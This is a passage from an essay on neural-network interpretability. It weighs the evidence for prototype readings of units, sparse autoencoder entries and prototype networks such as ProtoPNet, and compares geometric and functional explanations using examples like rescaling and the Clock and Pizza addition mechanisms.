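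Suppose a unit is active for 1,000 of 10,000 images, and 400 of the 10,000 contain a suitable curve. If 300 images are in both groups, using the label "curve" to predict activation gives 100 false positives and 700 false negatives. The prediction is right for 75% of the images with a curve, but images with a curve make up only 30% of those that activate the unit. The ten images that activate the unit most strongly might still all contain curves.

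Counting every active image equally may be too strict, because a weak activation has less effect on later layers. If the 300 curve images have an average activation of 10 and the other 700 images have an average of 3, the curve images account for 59% of the total activation (3,000 of 5,100).

Cammarata and colleagues used this second measure for unit 3b:379, which is active in 11% of cases and usually weakly. They found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its expected activation. They suggest that the rest comes from noisy images and from curves too subtle for a person to notice. To reveal such curves, they multiplied the previous layer's activations by the unit's weights and generated an image from the result. The image may show real curves, but the weights are biased towards simpler curve units, so the method tends to draw curves even where there are none. Several independent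 labellers would be a better check. Cammarata and colleagues also did not plot the two kinds of error against each other, because curves are so rare that labelling mistakes would dominate the count of missed ones.

The automated pipelines that describe sparse autoencoder entries can also test their descriptions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains a common test in which a language model describes an entry from examples, then predicts which texts in a new set activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the entry is active in 4 of 14 texts, always predicting "inactive" scores 71%, so false positives and false negatives need to be counted separately. The score also doesn't measure how strongly each text activates the entry, whereas a prototype reading is a claim about degrees of nearness.

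The same study compared 90 sparse autoencoders and found that this score correlated only weakly (rank correlation of about 0.3) with how well the entries worked for steering a model's output. An entry that is easy to describe may therefore not give control over the model.

### Running the same procedure on an untrained network

Another control is to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any pattern must come from the data, the network's design or the procedure itself. If the procedure gives equally good results on the random network, the results from the trained network can't be evidence of what training produced.

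In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models with random weights and had another model describe the autoencoders' entries. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained language models.

Many of these descriptions may be correct. Even a random transformer represents each word by its own vector, and traces of that vector reach later layers. A sparse autoencoder can therefore learn an entry that is active whenever the word "Tuesday" appears, and "the word Tuesday" is an accurate description of it. But the random model's predictions are noise, so the entry has no useful role in them. Heap and colleagues' result thus shows that even an accurate description doesn't imply that the network has learned to use what is described.

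A second reply is that an average score can hide real differences. A trained model might have entries for irony or legal argument where a random one has entries for single words, and both sets could be equally easy to describe. This is plausible, but showing it would also require measuring how abstract the entries are. The random control is also a harder test for claims about individual units. A random unit in an image classifier may well have a preferred orientation, but it would be surprising if ten such units covered all orientations and ignored colour.

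*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) randomised the sparse autoencoder instead of the language model. In its baselines, either the entries' directions or their activation patterns were partly random.

| Test | Partly random baselines | Fully trained sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict activations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few entries reveal a known property of the text | 0.69 | 0.72 |
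| How well changing entries changes the model's behaviour as intended | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling for a prototype reading because it comes from an intervention. With enough entries to choose from, one can often find some that change the output as intended, even if their directions have little to do with how the model works. Interventions therefore need random controls as much as descriptions do.

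### Interventions on units in language models

Despite the move from units to sparse autoencoders, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that the original MLP units can also be used to trace circuits, the small sets of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour. Circuits made of units performed as well as circuits of the same size made of sparse autoencoder entries. About a hundred units were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to a singular or plural subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state a city is in, changing small groups of units changed its answer. These results show that the units matter for the behaviour, though it takes a group of them to produce it.

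A group of units that matters for one task may also matter for many others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore measures both how necessary a circuit is for its task and how specific it is to that task. It also tests whether the results change when ablation sets units to their average instead of zero. Morcos and colleagues had found that averages did more damage than zeros in networks trained on CIFAR-10. For units in language models, the choice mattered less. One method of choosing the units gave a necessity of 0.49 with either value, and another gave 0.50 with zeros and 0.45 with averages. The second method showed a larger difference in two Llama models, where necessity fell from 0.49 and 0.48 with zeros to 0.36 and 0.39 with averages. Measured specificity was somewhat higher with averages for both methods.

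A unit's activation can carry information without affecting the answer. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking single coordinates of a model's attention outputs. One measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about which of two kinds of prompt the model received. The other measures how much the correct answer's log probability falls when the coordinate is set to zero. The rankings can disagree, in the extreme case because a unit has only zero outgoing weights. Removing such a unit changes nothing, even if it perfectly separates two equally common kinds of prompt and so provides one bit of information, the maximum.

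Descriptions and interventions can complement each other. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) discusses work that found small sets of units responsible for arithmetic, including units that detect whether a number in the problem lies in a certain range. It also describes a study of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in which short descriptions of units predicted their strong activations. Such descriptions may not hold for weak activations.

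Even a successful intervention doesn't establish a prototype reading. The second section described a row of radial units, centred on the whole numbers, whose activations a later unit combines into a total of about 1.77x. At x = 3, the total is 5.32, and removing the unit centred on 3 lowers it to 2.32. At x = 10, removing the same unit has almost no effect. The effect is concentrated near the supposed prototype, as a prototype reading predicts, even though the later unit computes only a position on a line. We can see this from the outgoing weights, which grow in proportion to each unit's centre.

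The same question applies to the curve units. Their ten overlapping bell-shaped responses might serve as ten separate templates, or together they might encode a single angle. One could test this by keeping the image fixed, setting one curve unit's activation to a series of values, and recording the units for circles and spirals. If those units use the activation as a measure of nearness to a curve, their response should change gradually with it, as it would when the curve in the image becomes clearer.

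### The evidence a prototype reading needs

In rough order of difficulty, a prototype reading needs evidence that:

1. the activation has a finite peak near real inputs and falls off in every direction from it;
2. nearness to the prototype predicts weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones, with separate counts of false positives and false negatives;
3. the same procedure gives clearly worse results on a network with random weights;
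4. removing the unit, along with any near-copies, harms the network's handling of inputs near the prototype more than removing comparable units does;
5. later layers respond to changes in the activation as they would to changes in nearness, and their weights don't point to another use.

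## Do networks built around prototypes explain themselves?

Checking each item on that list for an ordinary unit takes a separate experiment. Some researchers have designed networks in which certain units calculate distances to learned points. Such a unit has its best value at a finite point and gets worse in every direction from it, so the design guarantees the first two of the second section's four conditions. The rest of the design and the training determine whether the points lie near real data and whether later layers use the distances as measures of nearness.

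### A layer that calculates distances

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a network of this kind for the MNIST digits. An encoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image into a code z of 40 numbers between 0 and 1. The prototype layer holds 15 learned vectors of the same size, and its unit j calculates

dⱼ = ||z − pⱼ||²,

so here a match really does show up as a value near zero. The last layer gives each digit a score, which is a weighted sum of the 15 distances, and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder turns codes back into images, so it can also draw the prototypes.

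Training minimises

E + 0.05R + 0.05R₁ + 0.05R₂,

where E is the classification error and R measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the images. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, and R₂ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype. Suppose the codes are single numbers, with training images at 0, 1 and 10 and prototypes at 0 and 1. R₁ is then 0, but R₂ is 81/3 = 27, because no prototype is near 10. In a test on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images when Li and colleagues removed R₁. When they removed only R₂, some prototypes resembled one another and the set no longer covered the data.

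The digit network reached 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.24% for a version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototype layer. Li and colleagues follow one test image, a 6, through the network. Its three nearest prototypes all decode as 6s with differently shaped loops, and one of them is much nearer than the other two. The network gives the digit 6 a probability of 99.99%.

The image is classified as a 6 largely because the distances to the prototypes lower the other digits' scores more. The image is near those three prototypes, and each has a weight of about −11 for the digit 6, so the small distances subtract little from the score for 6. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the digit 0, so a large distance from it lowers the score for 0 a lot.

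A weighted sum of squared distances also simplifies. If the weights for one digit add up to S, and S isn't zero, then

w₁||z − p₁||² + w₂||z − p₂||² + … = S||z − c||² + constant, where c = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)/S.

In the weights that Li and colleagues published, the three 6 prototypes have a total weight of −32.88 for the digit 6, and the other twelve have a total of +25.48. S is therefore −7.40, and the score for 6 is highest at

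c = 4.44 × (average of the 6 prototypes) − 3.44 × (average of the others),

with both averages weighted. This is the first section's formula for a caricature, with the other digits as the norm and k = 3.44. If a coordinate averages 0.6 among the 6 prototypes and 0.4 among the others, c has a value of 1.29 there, which the encoder can't produce. The prototype layer calculates 15 exact distances, but the last layer uses them only to work out one distance per digit, to a point that the decoded pictures don't show.

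### Prototypes that count towards the wrong class

Training can also give a prototype a large weight for a class it doesn't resemble. One of the 15 digit prototypes decodes as a 2, but its weights are more negative for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than for 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues point out that this 2 would look like a 7 without its tail and like an 8 if its ends were joined.

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) reports a clearer mismatch in a network that separates 0s from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One of the network's four prototypes decodes as a clean 0, and the 12 test images nearest to it are all 0s, which the network classifies correctly. But when the researchers converted the prototype's weights into shares for the two classes, 66% went to "others". Under their formula, each extra unit of squared distance from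 the prototype therefore lowers the score for "others" by about 0.66 relative to the score for 0.

The network can still classify the 12 images correctly because a distance near zero adds almost nothing to either score, whatever its weight. The distances to the other three prototypes determine the predicted class, so a user who looked only at the nearest prototype would miss them.

In a related experiment with all ten digits, García-Cuesta and colleagues fixed the prototypes at random values and trained only the rest of the network. Accuracy was similar and the decoded pictures were still sharp. A sharp picture is therefore not evidence that training put the prototype in a good position, because the encoder and decoder can adapt to make an arbitrary point represent a digit. The researchers also stacked four prototype layers. The first layer's prototypes decoded as recognisable digits, but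 those in the third and fourth were almost indistinguishable, although the network reached 98.05% accuracy.

### Prototypes taken from real photographs

Chen, Li and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this type, in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They report that the earlier design's decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs, so ProtoPNet shows pieces of training photographs instead. It also compares parts of images rather than whole images.

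For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the convolutional layers produce a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, each with between 128 and 512 coordinates. A prototype is one vector of the same size, and each of the 200 bird species has ten. A prototype unit finds the distance d to the nearest of the 49 vectors in the grid and calculates

score = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a very small number. If we ignore ε, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. The score peaks when the distance is zero and approaches zero far away, so close matches contribute most. Because the score isn't linear in d², a weighted sum of scores doesn't reduce to a single distance as it does in the digit network.

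Training has three stages:

1. The network learns its convolutional layers and prototypes. Extra loss terms pull at least one vector in each image towards a prototype of the correct species and push all of its vectors away from the prototypes of other species. The last layer's weights stay at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for the others.
2. A projection step replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from any training image of its species.
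3. The last layer's weights become adjustable, with a penalty that pushes the weights for other species towards zero.

After the projection, every prototype equals the vector that the network calculates at one position in a real photograph, so it can't lie far from the data. Assigning each prototype to a species from the start also makes a mismatch like the one in García-Cuesta and colleagues' network less likely.

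The projection could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that it can't change the answer for an image if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. But with ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least 20 × log 2 ≈ 13.9. The theorem may therefore not cover many images, and one has to measure the effect on the rest.

In ProtoPNet's main example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 on one of its wing. The network multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for all of the species' prototypes. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same convolutional network without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks.

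### Do near vectors come from patches that look alike?

The head score of 6.499 means that two vectors are close. Saying "this head looks like that head" also implies that they are close because of something a person would see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that match for the network look alike to people, and whether patches that look alike to people match for the network.

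For the first test, they took correctly classified bird photographs and changed parts of them by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes to lower a prototype's score where it had matched and raise it somewhere else. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head came to match the bird's stomach better than its head, and the network still named the right species. They tried this on 200 images, using the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. At least one prototype's match moved in 99.5% of the images for one network and 93.0% for another.

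A prototype unit is tuned to a point in the space of grid vectors, but it can't be tuned to a point in the space of images. A colour photograph of this size contains 150,528 numbers, and a grid vector contains at most 512. So the image can change slightly in at least 150,016 independent directions while the vector stays practically the same. Much of this insensitivity is useful, since a bird's head should match the prototype whatever branch the bird is sitting on. But the convolutional layers, not the distance formula, determine which changes the network ignores, and these layers are as hard to interpret as in any other network.

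In the second test, which needed no deliberate deception, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces, to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. Three networks reached 80% to 82% accuracy when the test images of those species were compressed too, but only 45% to 50% when no test images were compressed. The test images of the other 100 species were the same both times, so accuracy on them did not change. If the networks had been equally accurate on both halves before, their accuracy on the species trained on compressed images must have fallen to between 9% and 18%.

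The prototypes' scores also fell sharply, though the images looked almost the same. The networks had used the compression traces to recognise species, and a user could not have learned this from the marked heads and wings. This is more worrying than the first result because it could happen by accident, for example if one hospital supplied most of the scans of a disease. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks are also sensitive to both kinds of change, but they argue that here the changes affect the explanations too.

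Their remedies helped only partly. Training on deliberately altered images cut the first test's success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal images fell by about 20 percentage points. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, removed most of the gap in accuracy and made the scores more consistent.

Purity, a common measure of prototype quality, may not reveal the problem. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for vision, defines it as the share of a prototype's most strongly activating images that belong to the most common class among them. A prototype that responds to a head plus compression traces could have perfect purity. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) mentions work that illustrates each prototype with several training images instead of one. This should make it easier to tell whether a prototype responds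 to a beak's shape or its colour, but it won't reveal compression traces that people can't see.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second explanation to each learned prototype, which implies that the picture alone isn't enough.

### Does the marked patch produce the score?

ProtoPNet also shows where it found a match. It enlarges the 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues object in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that this method assumes each vector in the grid describes only the corresponding part of the photograph. In most of the networks researchers had used, every vector depends on every pixel. Even in the network whose vectors depend on the fewest pixels, each depends on about 70% of them on average.

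Carmichael and colleagues therefore designed PixPNet, which restricts the convolutional layers so that each vector depends on a limited area of the image. It marks exactly that area, so pixels outside the marked area can't affect the match. Their criticism of the older networks is weaker than it may sound, though, because a pixel that can affect a vector may still have very little effect on it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure how much the pixels outside the box affect a prototype's score. They alter only those pixels, in whatever way lowers the score the most. If the box contained everything relevant, the score would stay the same. In one of their examples it fell by 75%. They also measure how far the box moves and how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one.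 Because the method searches for the most damaging changes, the results show how much these pixels can affect a score, which may be more than they usually do.

*xAI-CV* describes the opposite test, which masks the regions that belong to the most influential prototypes and measures how far the prediction falls. Both tests are necessary. Suppose a score depends on a bird's head and the sky behind it, but the explanation includes only the head. Masking the head will lower the score, so the explanation will pass this test. Changing only the sky will also change the score, which shows that the explanation left something out.

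To reduce the problem, Sacha and colleagues show the network each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the marked region masked, and penalise differences between the two score maps. They also mask random rectangles during training. Like PixPNet's restricted areas, these changes can make the box more accurate, but they don't bring the match inside it closer to human judgements of similarity, because a network can recognise compression traces even in a very small patch.

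### Is every convolutional classifier already a prototype model?

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, argue that a special prototype layer isn't needed for a network to count as self-explaining. Their theorem states that convolutional classifiers are self-explainable models whose prototypes are the weight vectors of the final layer. It concerns networks that average the vectors h₁, …, h_R from all R positions in the last grid and then take the dot product of the average with each class's weights cⱼ. The proof is one line:

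cⱼ·(h₁ + … + h_R)/R = (cⱼ·h₁ + … + cⱼ·h_R)/R.

Boubekki and Clemmensen define a self-explainable model as one that compares an encoder's output with prototypes using a similarity measure, then combines the results in a simple way. They allow the similarity to be a dot product, so averaging before taking the dot products gives the same result as averaging afterwards, and the theorem follows.

The theorem shows that a class's score is exactly the average of one contribution per position. If a bird's head gives a dot product of 8 and a patch of sky gives 2, the score for an image with only those two positions is 5. This helps map where a score comes from. But the proof assumes nothing about the weights except that the final layer is linear, so it also applies to a network with random weights and can't show that a weight vector resembles a bird or anything else. Because a dot product has no maximum,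 cⱼ isn't even the vector most "similar" to itself. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that end in several layers with activation functions between them.

Boubekki and Clemmensen themselves say that the weight vectors make poor prototypes. They calculated the average cosine between each class's prototypes and the activations of images from that class and from other classes. For the bird photographs, they found:

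| Prototypes | Same class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vectors of an ordinary classifier | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| One cluster centre per class | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The value of 0.51 is low partly because it is a cosine. Cosines depend on directions from zero, and the activations of all classes share a large component that does not help separate them. If two classes have averages of (10, 1) and (10, −1), the weights (0, 1) are ideal for picking out the first, but their cosine with its average is only 0.1. If all the bird activations had similar lengths, even weights that pointed exactly from the overall average to each class average would score only about 0.65. By contrast, ProtoPNet's prototypes have high cosines with every class, so the network must separate classes by small differences in distance.

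Boubekki and Clemmensen adopt a remedy from earlier work, keeping the trained encoder and replacing the final layer. They use k-means, a standard method for finding the centres of clusters, to place several centres among the activations of each class, then give each image the class of the nearest centre. With five centres per class, accuracy on the birds was 78.6%, compared with 79.1% for the original classifier. The new classifier does decide by nearness to points in the middle of real data.

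But it is a different classifier, and similar accuracy doesn't mean it gives the same answers. If the two made their mistakes on entirely different images, they would disagree on 42.3% of all images. Anyone using the centres to explain the original network would have to report how often the two agree, especially on images the original gets wrong. Boubekki and Clemmensen also cluster the vectors at individual positions, which gives an explanation for each part of an image. Accuracy on the birds fell from 75.2% with the encoder's final output alone to 52.8% when they added two earlier stages to get more detailed maps.

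### What exact distances leave unproved

In ProtoPNet, removing the woodpecker's head prototype would lower the species' score by exactly 6.499 times the prototype's weight. This holds even if the picture of the prototype is misleading. For an ordinary unit whose activation passes through many more layers, finding the effect of removal requires running the network again. Distances also offer a way to reject images that are far from every prototype, but this is less reliable here because an unfamiliar image can still produce a vector close to one of them.

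The distance can't prove that the woodpecker's red crown produced the score, which is a separate claim about the convolutional layers. One could test that claim by recolouring the crown, then restoring it and changing the background or the image compression instead. If the claim is right, the score should fall when the crown is recoloured and stay nearly the same after the other changes. Even then, the result would apply only to that ProtoPNet. An ordinary network trained on the same photographs might recognise the woodpecker in another way.

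## What does a geometric explanation say that a functional one does not?

An ordinary classifier and a ProtoPNet can give the same label to a photograph of a bird but compute it in different ways. A geometric explanation should reveal this difference, which a functional explanation might not, because it starts from how the weights and activations are arranged. How much the geometric explanation adds depends on our criterion for calling two networks the same.

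### Three ways in which two networks can be the same

Two networks *agree on the data* if they give the same outputs for every input in a given collection, such as 10,000 test images. They *agree on all inputs* if they compute the same mathematical function, giving the same outputs for every possible input. They have *the same internal arrangement* if the activations in a chosen layer form the same configuration of points in both, ignoring agreed differences such as how the units are numbered.

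Two networks that agree on a data set may still differ on other inputs. Even if they agree on all inputs, and so compute the same function, their hidden layers can be very different. Networks with identical hidden layers compute different functions if their output weights differ.

A functional explanation can cover only the data or all possible inputs. People often test one on the data and then rely on it for other inputs. A complete formula would predict the output for any new input without geometry, but for a network with 784 input pixels, the only complete formula anyone has is usually the full list of weights. A geometric explanation is meant to replace that list with a short description of an arrangement from which the outputs follow.

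### Two rules that give the same four answers

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a yes-or-no question about two conditions, and the answer is yes if exactly one of them holds. If +1 means that a condition holds and −1 means that it doesn't, the answer is yes when the two inputs have different signs. Two simple rules give this answer, with a positive output meaning yes:

sum rule: 1 − |x₁ + x₂|

difference rule: |x₁ − x₂| − 1

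| Input | Sum rule | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 1) | −3 | 1 |

The two rules agree on the four XOR cases, so no description of those cases can distinguish them. "Yes when the signs differ" fits both rules there, but it mispredicts the difference rule at (3, 1) and the sum rule at (3, −1).

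The geometry shows where the rules disagree. Under the sum rule, the inputs that get a yes form a strip around the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which passes through (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Under the difference rule, the inputs that get a no form a strip around the line x₁ = x₂, which passes through the other two points. The strips overlap in a diamond around the origin, where |x₁| + |x₂| is less than 1, and there the sum rule gives yes and the difference rule gives no. The answers are reversed outside both strips, where |x₁| and |x₂| differ by more than 1. If x₁ and x₂ each range from −2 to 2, the rules disagree on 37.5% of the resulting square.

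Each rule needs only two ReLU units. A network for the sum rule can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and subtract both from 1. Its hidden layer sends both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (0, 0) in activation space, while (1, 1) goes to (2, 0) and (−1, −1) goes to (0, 2). The corresponding network for the difference rule merges (1, 1) and (−1, −1) instead. This arrangement also lets us predict the one input each network gets wrong if we remove its first hidden unit, which is (1, 1) for the sum network and (1, −1) for the difference network.

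### Rescaling can change which points are neighbours

A complete formula for the function would have separated those two rules on new inputs, but it can't separate two networks that agree on all inputs. Such networks are easy to make. For example, we can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The unit's activation becomes ten times as large, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), but the next layer receives exactly the same input as before.

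Suppose a layer has two units, and three inputs produce the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0). If we multiply the first unit's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but (1, 0) moves to (10, 0) and the nearest neighbour becomes (0, 2). Anyone who had explained the network's treatment of the first input by its nearness to the second would now have to name the third instead.

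| Rescaling units preserves | Rescaling units can change |
|---|---|
| each unit's boundary in the layer's input space | distances and nearest neighbours |
| the order in which a unit ranks inputs | angles and cosines between activations |
| whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of activations | the clusters that a method such as k-means finds |
| whether a point lies on a straight line between two others | the direction in which the activations vary most |
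| the number of dimensions the activations span, and any loops or holes in their shape | the order in which units rank by size of activation |

An explanation that relies on anything in the right-hand column needs a reason for measuring distance one way rather than another. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation over the data cancels the rescaling, but a unit that hardly affects the output then influences the distance as much as an important one. Multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight also cancels the rescaling, because 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the distance then depends on what each unit contributes to the next layer. This is a good choice for studying what the network uses, but a unit usually has many outgoing weights, so we have to say which contributions we mean.

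Training with weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, may also determine the scale. Ignoring its bias, a unit with an incoming weight vector of length 1 and a single outgoing weight of 1 has a penalty of 2. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 raises the penalty to 100.01. Weight decay therefore favours units whose incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large. Rescaling also leaves the output exactly unchanged only for some activation functions. GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2, isn't one of them, but in MLP units that multiply two weighted sums, the sum with no activation function can usually be rescaled without changing the output.

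Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much the weights can vary without changing the outputs in networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged. Rescaling one unit is the special case in which Q stretches a single axis. In a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task.

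Researchers often compare networks with one another, or with brains, through a similarity matrix, which lists the dot product between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights forces this matrix to reflect the task, while low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Noise in the incoming weights is multiplied by the outgoing weights before it reaches the output, and noise in the outgoing weights is multiplied by the hidden activations. In a network that tolerates both, the outgoing weights and activations must therefore be small, and Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest sum of squares across the two all share one similarity matrix. This is a principled reason to take distances seriously in networks that tolerate noise in their weights, though for networks with activation functions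 the evidence comes from simulations.

Some interventions can also distinguish networks that agree on all inputs. In the example, adding 1 to the rescaled activation changes the next layer's input by a tenth as much as adding 1 to the original activation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this in terms borrowed from physics: many internal arrangements are equivalent if we compare only their outputs on observed data, and fewer are if we also compare their responses to interventions.

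### One skull from two networks

Braun and colleagues chose the elephant deliberately, so it shows only what is possible. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that nobody designed to differ. Each computes a pixel's colour from the pixel's position and its distance from the centre, so one picture shows the network's output at every pixel. The first draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones to mutate. The second had the same architecture but started from random weights, and Kumar and colleagues trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

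We can also draw each hidden unit's activation as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry seems to appear only in the output layer, after 12 layers without it.

If an early layer sends a pixel and its mirror image to the same point in activation space, every later layer must give the same output for both, so no change to the later weights can make the picture asymmetric. If the two points differ and the later weights happen to give them the same colour, most changes to those weights will break the symmetry. The skull isn't perfectly symmetric, so in the Picbreeder network the points can only nearly coincide. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in that network, changing a single weight could widen the mouth or make the skull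 wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning.

The contrast remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the activations along their main directions of variation, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. This is evidence against the objection that the trained network is just as orderly, but along directions that don't match its individual units. For symmetry, a more basic reply is that two activations that differ will still differ after any rotation.

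The comparison is better evidence of how different two networks can be than of what gradient descent does. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated pictures, which favours networks whose mutations produce something recognisable, and the paper analyses only three Picbreeder pictures in depth. The two networks' outputs also match only on the pixels of one picture, and may differ beyond its edges. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are similarly disordered inside. They mention that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave a wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 could have used separate mechanisms for different objects, or a single unreliable one.

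### Addition on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two whole numbers a and b in this way, starting again at 59. In most of these networks, the learned vectors for the 59 numbers lie on several circles. On one circle, the number a has the vector

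Eₐ = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59,

where k is a whole number that differs between circles.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described a mechanism that adds the angles of a and b, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. For each possible answer c, a circle then contributes cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score, which is highest for the correct answer. A second mechanism, the Pizza, averages the two vectors instead:

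(Eₐ + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. But the distance of the midpoint from the centre depends on a − b, and this adds a factor to the score:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The factor is small when a and b lie almost opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 is exactly opposite 7, and 2 is exactly opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10, so the midpoint alone can't give the right answer for both.

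A list of correct sums fits the Clock and Pizza mechanisms equally well. The geometry predicts that a Pizza network with only one circle should make mistakes for particular differences between a and b. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network with constant attention weights. With one circle, its overall accuracy was 32.8%, and its accuracy was zero for certain differences. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

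We can work out which pairs should be hardest. The three main circles in the first network have k = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factor is 0.03 on the first circle, because 17 × 26/59 is about seven and a half turns. It is 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two circles, so they can compensate for the first. With all three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza different?

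Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same arrangement and that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They start from an earlier finding that a first-layer unit's total is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the angles φ and ψ belong to the unit. If φ and ψ are equal, this becomes

cos φ × (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ × (sin wa + sin wb).

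The two brackets are the coordinates of Eₐ + E_b, which is twice the midpoint. All the units that share a value of w therefore depend on the inputs only through the midpoint, and their totals together form a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the totals need four coordinates and form a torus, a surface like a ring doughnut's.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In a group of units from each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, as expected for a disc. A different design, which passes on the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them, needed four dimensions. Hundreds of further training runs gave similar results, and the two attention designs were almost indistinguishable. In both, units tended to be most active when a and b were nearly equal, which had seemed to be characteristic of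 the Pizza.

The researchers also counted holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. Rescaling the units would not change these counts, though it might change the shares of variance. Estimating the counts from a finite set of points still requires a measure of distance, and the software sometimes identified a ring as a disc when its hole was small but visible to the researchers.

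This is strong evidence that the two designs begin with the same disc. I doubt it settles the whole dispute, because the shared disc doesn't explain why one of the original networks lost accuracy for nearly opposite numbers and the other didn't. Later weights can use the same arrangement differently, and the remaining 1% of the variance may matter.

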